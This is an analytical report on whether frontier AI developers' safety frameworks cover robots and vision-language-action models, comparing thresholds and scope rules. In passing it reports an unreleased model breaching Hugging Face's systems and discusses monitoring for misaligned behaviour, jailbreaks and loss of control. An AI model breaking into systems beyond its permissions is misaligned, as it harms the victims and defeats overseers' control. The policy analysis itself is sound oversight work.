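# How Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Treat Robots and Physical Action

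## What the frameworks are and how models control robots

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which abilities of its most advanced models could lead to extreme harm, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, METR itself proposed the idea in 2023 and the first policy followed that September. Twenty companies have since promised to write one, most of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025.

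These frameworks cover only severe harm, which each developer defines in its own way. Everyday product safety, such as preventing a household robot from breaking someone's wrist, falls under other rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, refers readers to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts for concerns short of catastrophe. The frameworks become relevant when a model that controls machinery could contribute to far more serious harm.

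The threat models METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In all of these, the model mostly contributes information or code, and people or computers do the rest. A robot turns the model's output into movement, and it is not obvious whether wording that developers wrote with those threats in mind also covers this.

### From threat model to release decision

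OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in the most detail. The company starts with a threat model, a causal account of how something a model can do could lead to severe harm. From this it derives a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do, on its own or when used by someone, to raise the risk meaningfully.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. It calls these risks Tracked Categories and measures them at every covered deployment. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and it must be possible to build a test that closely tracks the capability. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three Tracked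 Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Risks that worry the company but fail a criterion can become Research Categories, for which it mainly promises further study and better tests.

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

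To assess what a model can do, staff run automated tests with scores set in advance as warning signs. They can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. To measure what a capable attacker could get out of the model, they use its strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

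The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report follows, which lists how the harm could occur in that particular deployment, the protections against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The protections must address both malicious users and a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Every stage requires judgment, and a high test score does not by itself block a release.

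A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers do not know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks from a high-level goal alone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

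Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development at this point until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it did not contain those safeguards. OpenAI worked out stronger requirements over the summer, partly in response to a separate incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and stricter isolation for all work on Astra. Some Astra training continued under the new rules, while much of the rest stayed paused. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update.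 The threshold worked as a warning, but the response to it was still largely unwritten, and a threshold for robots could easily have the same gap.

The other developers use variations of this scheme. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines Critical Capability Levels as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one. If it would, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta commits to stopping development. The xAI policy that METR surveyed in 2025 relied heavily on benchmark scores, and METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. xAI has since published a newer version.

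Anthropic has moved furthest from the original design. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version paired each capability level with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has listed its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has a narrower clause of the same kind. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. So even where a threshold plainly covers a robot,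 readers still need to check how much the developer has committed to do.

### Planner models and vision-language-action models

A language model produces text, and a robot needs motor commands. Engineers bridge the two in two main ways.

In one arrangement, the model acts as a planner. An engineer gives it the user's request, a list of actions the robot's software can perform, such as driving to a place or grasping an object, and usually a camera image. The model chooses the next action. The robot's controller works out the joint angles and forces, performs the action and reports back, and the model chooses again. Google's SayCan system of 2022 was an early example. A language model estimated how useful each of the robot's learned skills would be as the next step towards the request, and a separately trained component estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current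 position. The robot then performed the skill for which the product of the two estimates was highest. The language model needed no training on robots, which remains the method's attraction. Anyone with access to a capable general model can connect it to a robot, and the model's developer may never know.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly. To build RT-2 in 2023, Google DeepMind researchers started with models trained on images and text from the web, then trained them further on recordings of robots performing tasks. They divided each component of a movement, such as the gripper's shift along one axis or how far it opens, into 256 steps and wrote each step as a token, the unit a language model takes in and generates. The model could then predict the next movement the same way it predicts the next word. Many later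 VLAs replace these tokens with an added module that generates smooth trajectories, but they too usually begin with a general vision-language model.

One base model can support both a chat product and a robot because both uses draw on the ability to recognise objects, follow instructions and anticipate ordinary physical cause and effect, which the model learns in the expensive part of training. With a planner, the robot may run on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the chatbot. Building a VLA involves extra training that changes the weights, so the robot runs on a modified version of the chat model. Some systems use both a planner and a VLA. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, a planner breaks a task into steps and passes them in plain language to a VLA. Both models derive from the Gemini family, which also powers the company's chatbot.

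The two arrangements raise different difficulties for anyone applying a safety framework. A safety filter built for text could at least process a planner's sentences or function calls, but it could not interpret a VLA's stream of gripper displacements, where any danger lies in what the gripper is holding. A VLA is visibly a new model, though, and its maker knows that it is for robots, whereas a planner may have passed all its tests as a chat model months before somebody connected it to a robot arm.

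### The five documents and their dates

Any conclusion about these policies applies only to the wording it is based on, and that wording changes quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were administrative, but others altered what a threshold covers. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, readers could have taken the February text on "doubling" AI progress to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 excluded that reading. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The latest version is 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on a page it updated on 2 December.

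Of the frameworks already being replaced, OpenAI's is the oldest. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In its own post that day, OpenAI more mildly promised to "evolve" the document so that it covers training as well as deployment and better reflects future models and "the environments in which they operate". That phrase could include physical environments, though the rest of the post concerns computer networks and training runs. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, so version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is the text to read for now. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological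 and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The loss-of-control tier has no direct counterpart among the Preparedness Framework's Tracked Categories.

Google DeepMind listed version 3.1 as its latest in July 2026. In December 2025, METR still listed the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 as Meta's policy. The other four companies have all revised their texts or announced a revision since then, so Meta may well have a newer document too, and it is worth checking for one before relying on the February 2025 text. xAI's current policy is also called the Frontier AI Framework, but the xAI document in METR's survey was called the Risk Management Framework.

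| Developer | Document | Version and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Newest version on Anthropic's page of 2 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI announced changes on 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Newest version on Google DeepMind's page in July 2026 |
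| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | On METR's list in December 2025; later status unconfirmed |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework | 30 June 2026 | Newer than the xAI policy in METR's survey |

The companies with these frameworks vary widely in their involvement with robots. Google DeepMind is the most directly involved, with its Gemini Robotics line of planners and VLAs. OpenAI had closed its first robotics team by 2021 and later began to build another. Meta set up a humanoid robot group in its Reality Labs division in 2025. Elon Musk leads both xAI and its sister company Tesla, which is developing the humanoid robot Optimus. Anthropic is known for language models rather than robots, but it has tested how much its model Claude helps people program a robot dog.

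### Four verdicts on coverage

Four possible verdicts describe a framework's coverage of robots more precisely than a yes or no, because a framework's wording can apply to robots without mentioning them.

Coverage is *express* when the developer names robots or physical actuation in the framework as a risk it assesses. A passing mention is not enough, such as when a company lists robotics among the sciences that AI could speed up but doesn't commit to assessing what a model does with a robot.

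*Implied* coverage means that a framework does not name robots, but the wording of a threshold would apply to a model that controls one. For example, a threshold might describe a model that can carry out every step of a mass-casualty attack without human help. A model that did this by steering drones would meet the threshold, as would one that did it by hacking. The weakness of implied coverage is that the company's evaluations may miss such an ability if they consist of written questions and coding tasks.

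Coverage is *discretionary* when the framework would apply to the robot only if the developer chose to add or extend a risk category. The framework must also state how a new risk can be added, such as through OpenAI's review of its Tracked Categories against the five criteria. A general right to amend the text is not enough. METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve documents it surveyed, so if such a right counted as coverage, every risk would be covered.

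Everything else is *not covered*. That includes harms too small for the framework, such as a warehouse robot killing one worker, regardless of how serious the failure is or what other laws apply. Each verdict is for a particular robot and harm, so one document can receive different verdicts. For example, it might cover by implication an automated laboratory that makes a pathogen, but not cover a humanoid that injures people on a factory floor.

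## Finding what the five texts say about robots

Express coverage is the easiest of the four verdicts to check, because a framework that names robots as a risk must contain some word for them. In the current texts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the letters "robot" occur once, in Anthropic's policy, as part of the word "robotics", which refers there to a field of research. Meta's framework of February 2025 has no risk domain for robots. None of the five therefore gives express coverage. The single mention still needs a careful reading, because Anthropic has since announced that it met the threshold in which the word appears.

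### A search anyone can repeat

To check a framework for references to robots, a reader can download the developer's own copy of the current version, note its number and date, and search the whole file for nine terms: robot, embodied, physical, actuator, hardware, equipment, vehicle, drone and vision-language-action. The list includes less obvious terms because a developer can describe a machine without calling it a robot. A threshold for automated laboratories, for instance, would more likely contain the word "equipment" than "robot".

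The search has to include footnotes, appendices and glossaries, since developers often put their most important definitions there. OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote on the first page. Anthropic explains in footnotes what it means by catastrophic risk and by a doubled rate of progress. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model in its glossary.

Short stems work better than whole words or phrases. "Robot" also finds "robotics" and "robotic", and "embod" finds "embodiment". Formatting can also cause searches for longer terms to fail. The narrow columns in OpenAI's threshold tables split words across lines, so "complete" becomes "com-plete" in a clause about laboratory equipment, and some search tools will miss it. Anthropic's file has invisible characters between some words, which can make a phrase search fail. If a result matters, it's worth also reading the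 threshold tables in full, since they run to only a few pages in each document.

Reading the paragraph around each hit shows what the word refers to and whether the developer promises to assess it. In most cases, the word refers to something other than robots or the developer makes no such promise.

| Developer and version | "Robot" | Other terms found | What the words refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
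| Anthropic, 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Once, in "robotics" | None | A field of research that AI could speed up |
| OpenAI, 2 (15 April 2025) | None | "Equipment" three times, "physical" and "hardware" twice each | Equipment for making a biological threat; obstacles to building a nuclear weapon; computer security |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (17 April 2026) | None | None | No hits to explain |
| Meta, February 2025 | No robot risk domain | Not counted | Its risk domains are cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons |
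| xAI, 30 June 2026 | None | "Embodied" once | A model running inside agent software |

Meta's row in the table is less informative than the others. The two risk domains it lists show that the framework does not expressly cover robots, but the table would not include a passing mention of robots elsewhere in the document.

Google DeepMind does the most work on robots of the five companies, yet its framework contains none of the nine terms. The company may address robot safety in other documents, but anyone who wants to apply the framework to a robot has to argue from thresholds written in general terms.

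### Anthropic's robotics passage

The word "robotics" appears in Anthropic's table of capability thresholds, in the row "Automated R&D in key domains". The threshold covers AI that could do all the work of a large, leading research team by itself, or speed that work up dramatically, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic gives four examples of these fields: energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

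The concern here is the speed of invention. If one state or company could complete decades of robotics research in a couple of years, it might have large numbers of cheap autonomous machines before anyone else had worked out how to respond. A model could cause this without being connected to a robot, by designing better motors, simulators and training methods for human engineers to build. Running robots is not research, so a model could run ten thousand humanoids in factories without approaching the threshold. Helping one engineer program a robot faster would not be enough either, because the comparison is with the work of a whole leading team.

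Anthropic then says its evaluations for this row will focus "for now" on AI research and development alone. It gives three reasons: AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems, ability in it is easier to assess than ability in other fields, and faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly.

Under the last reason, AI research serves as an early warning for everything else, including robotics. This is reasonable if robotics speeds up after AI research does. Robots also depend on motors, batteries, factories and recordings of physical work, all of which could hold robotics back after AI research had accelerated, and the warning would then come early. The warning is less reliable if robotics speeds up independently, for example through a very large effort to collect data from working robots. Anthropic's evaluations could then show nothing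 unusual while one of its four example fields was changing fast. The policy contains no date or condition for extending the evaluations to robotics.

Two developments would meet the threshold in practice, and both concern AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

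Anthropic counts the acceleration as dramatic when it observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. In its example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Progress has doubled if that scale grows 81-fold in one year, which would normally take two. Version 3.1 excluded the reading that only productivity must double. That would be a much weaker standard, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress.

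The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In version 3.4, Anthropic settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. This would not meet the threshold, which Anthropic intends to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

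A model that could do the work of every researcher at a leading robotics laboratory would fit the row's description almost word for word. But it would meet neither of Anthropic's practical tests unless it could also replace Anthropic's own researchers or had sped up AI progress as a whole. This gap may be small, since much of robotics research is now machine learning, and a model that could do robotics research would probably be good at machine learning too. Anthropic's tests leave out the rest of robotics research, such as building prototypes and finding out why a gripper drops things.

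### What Anthropic's November announcement covered

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A week earlier, it had written only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met it, but described that assessment as uncertain. The disclosure and the assessment are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

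METR, an outside reviewer, had already assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

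The argument that Anthropic's "Automated R&D in key domains" threshold has been met was entirely about the pace of AI progress. Robotics is one of the key domains, but Anthropic has not said that it found a dangerous level of ability in robotics. Its announcement about the threshold does not depend on any assessment of robotics research or of what Claude can do with a robot.

Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold also concern AI development. They include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI-development activity, checked by AI systems for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. Anthropic also wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Some of this would help if Claude were controlling machinery, because a jailbreak that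 works on a chatbot may well work on a robot planner built from the same model, and alignment problems could carry over too. But the plan doesn't include any tests on robots or rules about connecting a model to one.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. At this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that no user or group of users, even with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. The recommendation isn't limited to particular weapons or methods, so it would cover a catastrophic attack with autonomous machines. It may be the policy's broadest protection against robots, but it applies only after a threshold about AI research has been met, and Anthropic declines to commit to it unilaterally.

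### Where keywords mislead

The only hit in xAI's framework, the word "embodied", refers to software rather than robots. xAI (2026) writes that frontier models "embodied in agentic harnesses" are already capable of highly advanced software engineering. In robotics, an embodied model is one with a body, such as an arm or a wheeled base. An agentic harness is software that runs a model in a loop, passing it the results of each step and letting it use tools such as a code editor or command line. The sentence is in xAI's section on cyberattacks, and the rest of it describes help with finding targets, writing exploits and planning operations, so it does not count as express coverage of robots.

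The search hits in OpenAI's framework are more varied. "Hardware" appears twice in its security controls, once for login protection built into devices and once for buying equipment from reputable suppliers. "Physical" refers once to the security of data centres. It also appears in a note where OpenAI explains why it moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its Tracked Categories, citing physical barriers such as access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. OpenAI treats these barriers as obstacles that slow an attacker, but does not discuss whether a model controlling machines could help someone overcome them.

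The remaining hit, in OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological and chemical threats, matters much more. The threshold includes a model that people can connect to "tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human intervention, which could describe an automated laboratory. The search finds this clause only because "equipment" is on the list of search terms, so someone who searched for "robot" alone would conclude that OpenAI's framework has nothing to do with machines.

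Adding more words to the list can cause problems because some have more than one meaning. Companies use "agent" for AI systems that act on their own, but in Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "agent design and deployment" refers to designing and using a pathogen or chemical. "Deployment" in that row means using a weapon, while in most of the policy it means putting a model into use.

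A keyword search works better when followed by a second reading for descriptions of what a machine would do. Useful phrases include "without human intervention", "execution", "large-scale violence", "high-stakes settings" and "shut down". Google's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk domain covers help with the development, preparation and execution of an attack. xAI wants to prevent the use of its models for large-scale violence, and its definition of loss of control includes people losing the ability to shut down a model. None of these passages mentions robots, but each could apply to one. Whether it does depends on the rest of the threshold, so the second reading can only produce a list of passages that may cover robots by implication.

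Google and xAI also leave room to consider risks beyond those they list. Google says it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other domains and will update its approach as appropriate. xAI says it may identify and assess other risks relevant to a particular model. Either company could therefore assess risks from robots without first changing its stated method, though neither has promised to.

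### What earlier versions contained

Earlier versions of a framework can show whether the company removed robots from it or has been moving towards including them. The headings and change logs of the five frameworks show no robot category that a developer later dropped. A passing mention in an old version might not appear in a change log, so being certain about a particular version requires running the same search on it.

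The framework's history shows how robotics probably came to be included in Anthropic's framework. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.0, from October 2024, added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic thought this ability might also give early warning that AI could automate research in other domains. Version 2.1, from March 2025, split the threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher who works only remotely, so the comparison excluded laboratory work with physical equipment from the start.

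The list of key domains most likely entered the policy in the February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0. The changelog never mentions robotics, and the later changes it records to this row concern how to decide whether AI research has accelerated enough. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each version from 3.1 to 3.4, so readers can check this quickly. If this inference is right, robotics moved from an unnamed "other domain" to a named example in 2026, but Anthropic's evaluations still covered only AI research.

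OpenAI's first version, a "beta" from December 2023, had categories for cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI split up model autonomy, making self-improvement a Tracked Category and long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories. It also moved persuasion out of the framework. The log for version 2 lists twelve key changes, none of which mentions robots. The clause about tools and equipment was already in the beta, before most of the recent interest in connecting language models to robots.

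Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The first had a threshold for autonomy, which described a model that could acquire resources and run additional copies of itself on "hardware it rents". The keyword is again a false match, since the hardware is computers. The company dropped that threshold in version 2.0 and added one for harmful manipulation in version 3.0. Google lists six changes in version 3.1, including a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, a single domain combining AI research with misalignment, and a glossary. Google has so far used the new tier only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for models that might undermine human control, though it writes that it may add others. The tier could also have suited accidents and attacks with robots that fall short of catastrophe.

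xAI's earlier Risk Management Framework concentrated on malicious use and loss of control. xAI now has four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It adopted them from the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps to explain why the list resembles those of other companies and why a firm so closely linked to Tesla's humanoid has no entry for robots. Meta's February 2025 framework was its first, so there is no older Meta text to compare.

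### NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft

NVIDIA and Amazon are a good test of whether companies that build robots, or the models that run them, write about robots in their frameworks. NVIDIA develops GR00T, a family of models that control humanoid robots, and sells the chips and simulation software that many robotics companies use. By mid-2025, Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses and an AI model, DeepFleet, to direct their movements. METR's survey of twelve companies includes both, along with Microsoft. Microsoft's robotics work consists mostly of research models such as Magma, which can operate a robot arm as well as software.

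Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, sets critical thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, covers the first two but replaces the third with advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks independently, including AI research. Neither framework has a category for robots. One could argue that Microsoft's third category is broad enough to cover an expert-level physical task, but Amazon's framework has no comparable category, even though Amazon has far more robots than Microsoft.

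NVIDIA's framework names familiar frontier risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale unlawful discrimination. But it also scores each model partly by its intended use and how autonomously it will operate. A model that answers questions and a model that steers a forklift could therefore receive different scores even if they had the same abilities. Under the frameworks built on capability thresholds, connecting a model to a forklift doesn't change its assessment unless the developer treats the connection as a reason to assess the model again.

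## Deciding whether a robot model falls within a framework's scope

A threshold has no effect on a robot model that the developer never assesses, even if the threshold's wording fits that model. Each framework therefore needs a scope rule that determines which models and releases the developer must assess, and when it must reassess them. A model that is in scope can still be left uncovered if none of the thresholds fits it.

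Scope rules matter more for robots than for chatbots. A new chatbot is often a developer's flagship model, which every framework covers. A robot model is more likely to be a modified version of something the developer has already assessed, or a small model for one kind of machine. Sometimes a customer connects an existing chat model to a robot arm, so there is no new model to assess.

### Rules that depend on what the model can do

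OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including important ones that only its own staff use
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions
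- minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) that turn out to be much more capable than expected

The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The example about deployment conditions looks the most useful for robots, because it can apply when the model itself has not changed. OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Such a change counts if it means that the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. An official robot-control feature from OpenAI would surely be significant, but it is less clear that the reports would stop applying. A Capabilities Report about biology, hacking and AI research would mostly stay accurate after the model gained the ability to control a robot. The Safeguards Report is more likely to go out of date, since it describes protections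 for a particular deployment.

A footnote narrows the rule for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from an earlier model. If OpenAI found that the earlier model did not cross a High threshold, the new ones "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Most VLAs are fine-tuned models, so this exemption could exclude a large share of robots.

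The exemption is sensible for the threats OpenAI tracks. Training a model on recordings of robot grippers is unlikely to make it better at hacking or virology, and often weakens abilities it had before. If the original model was below High, the robot version almost certainly is too. But this inference only works for abilities that the original model had and OpenAI tested. A VLA's main ability is controlling a body, which the original model could not do directly. This is arguably a significant increase in capability, but the framework measures capability against the Tracked Categories, and learning to stack crates does not move a robot towards any of them.

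OpenAI's newest models are too capable for the exemption. By August 2026, when it raised the alarm about Astra, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity, and its *Safety overview* (2026) puts the released GPT-6 Astra at Critical. A VLA fine-tuned from either model would fall under the general rule, even if the extra training had erased most of the parent's hacking knowledge. OpenAI would then have to consider whether the parent's safeguards still worked. For Astra, these include monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside user's copy of the model uses tools. That monitoring might not cover a robot that ran the weights on its own computer, perhaps without a network connection. Under the framework's text, this would be a good reason for a new assessment, though the assessment would be about cyberattacks.

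A rule based on what a model could plausibly do also relies on the developer guessing the model's abilities accurately before testing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not running its new monitoring on it. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, which takes roughly 20% more computing. This requirement applies regardless of a model's purpose, so it would cover a robot model in that class without anyone having to imagine how a robot might cause a catastrophe.

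Google's rule has a similar structure. Google assesses a new frontier model against its capability levels before the first external deployment. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To find out, staff check versions that have completed post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. They look at the model's provenance, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks.

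Modality is the kind of data a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or robot movements. Turning a Gemini model into a VLA adds a new kind of output, so it should at least prompt Google to consider whether the model needs another assessment. But modality is mostly relevant to whether the model has new capabilities. If a model is below all of Google's capability levels, Google accepts its risks because it lacks the abilities needed for the severe scenarios in the framework, which concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. A new ability such as folding laundry does not weaken that argument. Google could therefore agree that a VLA has an important new capability and still reasonably conclude that its rule does not require another assessment.

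OpenAI and Google both decide whether to assess a model based on their existing thresholds, so a danger that no threshold covers rarely gives them a reason to assess a robot model. Adding a robot threshold would partly fix this, because a vision-language-action (VLA) model might then have a plausible chance of reaching it.

Google may also run the same check on models that are not on the frontier, such as a small robot model, but it need not. It may skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. Companies often release robot models this way. When Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, it offered the planner to developers generally but the VLA, which produces the movements, only to selected partners. Under the framework's current text, the VLA would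 be more likely than the planner to qualify for the exception.

### Rules that depend on release or the calendar

Anthropic has the broadest rule. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The rule applies regardless of a model's size, modality or closeness to the frontier, so a robot model that Anthropic released to the public would have to be included.

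However, a model released just after one Risk Report's cut-off date might not be covered until the next report, half a year or more later. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if a new public model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but a VLA with ordinary language skills would not meet that condition. It could operate in buildings for months before a Risk Report covered it.

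A VLA might also get little attention in the report. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, so it could group a VLA with the Claude model it came from, even though their outputs are very different. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, makes judgement calls about what it means. The report must at least discuss the threats in the policy's table, but none of them is about operating robots.

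Anthropic's rule is narrower for models that only its own staff use. A report covers an internal model if the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Reports always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so a model running a large laboratory with no people in it would be in scope. Operating machinery is not enough to put an internal model in scope, so a report would not cover one that sorted parcels in an Anthropic mailroom.

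Meta has replaced its February 2025 framework, so the earlier version no longer applies when deciding what is in scope. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, introduced a substantially revised and renamed second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It adds loss of control to the existing domains of cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta still has no risk domain for robots, but loss of control is one more domain that might apply to them.

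Meta applies its standards to all its "frontier deployments", whether it releases a model openly, offers controlled access through an application programming interface (API), or keeps it closed. Including open releases helps cover robotics, because robot makers often want to run a copy of the weights on the robot itself. But the standards are limited to "frontier" deployments. In the commitments that Meta and other companies made at Seoul in 2024, frontier AI meant highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By that definition, a control model for a humanoid would be out of scope unless it was also a leading general model.

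Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and evaluates models before wider deployment. In between, it may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, if the model's "use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk", or if it has reason to think its basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. Like OpenAI's example about deployment conditions, the condition about integrations can apply to a model that has not changed. But xAI writes only that it "may" run these smaller evaluations, so connecting Grok to a machine would not oblige the company to do anything before the next yearly assessment.

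### Four robots under the five rules

The table applies the rules to four kinds of robot. "In scope" means the developer has to assess the model, even if no threshold covers what the robot does.

| Robot | Verdict | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A VLA the developer builds on its own frontier model | In scope at Anthropic once public; at the other four, depends on the developer's judgement | Anthropic covers "all publicly deployed models"; OpenAI requires a plausible chance of reaching a threshold; Google requires a new frontier model or a material change; Meta and xAI limit their rules to frontier models |
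| A small VLA the developer trains separately | In scope at Anthropic once public; optional at Google; ordinarily out of scope at OpenAI, Meta and xAI | Google "may" check models not on the frontier; a small robot model is unlikely to reach OpenAI's thresholds or count as frontier at Meta or xAI |
| A robot company's machine that calls a frontier model through an API | The model is in scope; connecting it to the robot does not by itself require a new assessment | The rules apply to the developer's models and deployments, not to each customer's product |
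| Tesla's Optimus, if Grok controlled it | Grok is in scope; whether xAI assesses its use in the robot is up to xAI | xAI "may" evaluate a model when its use or integrations materially increase risk |

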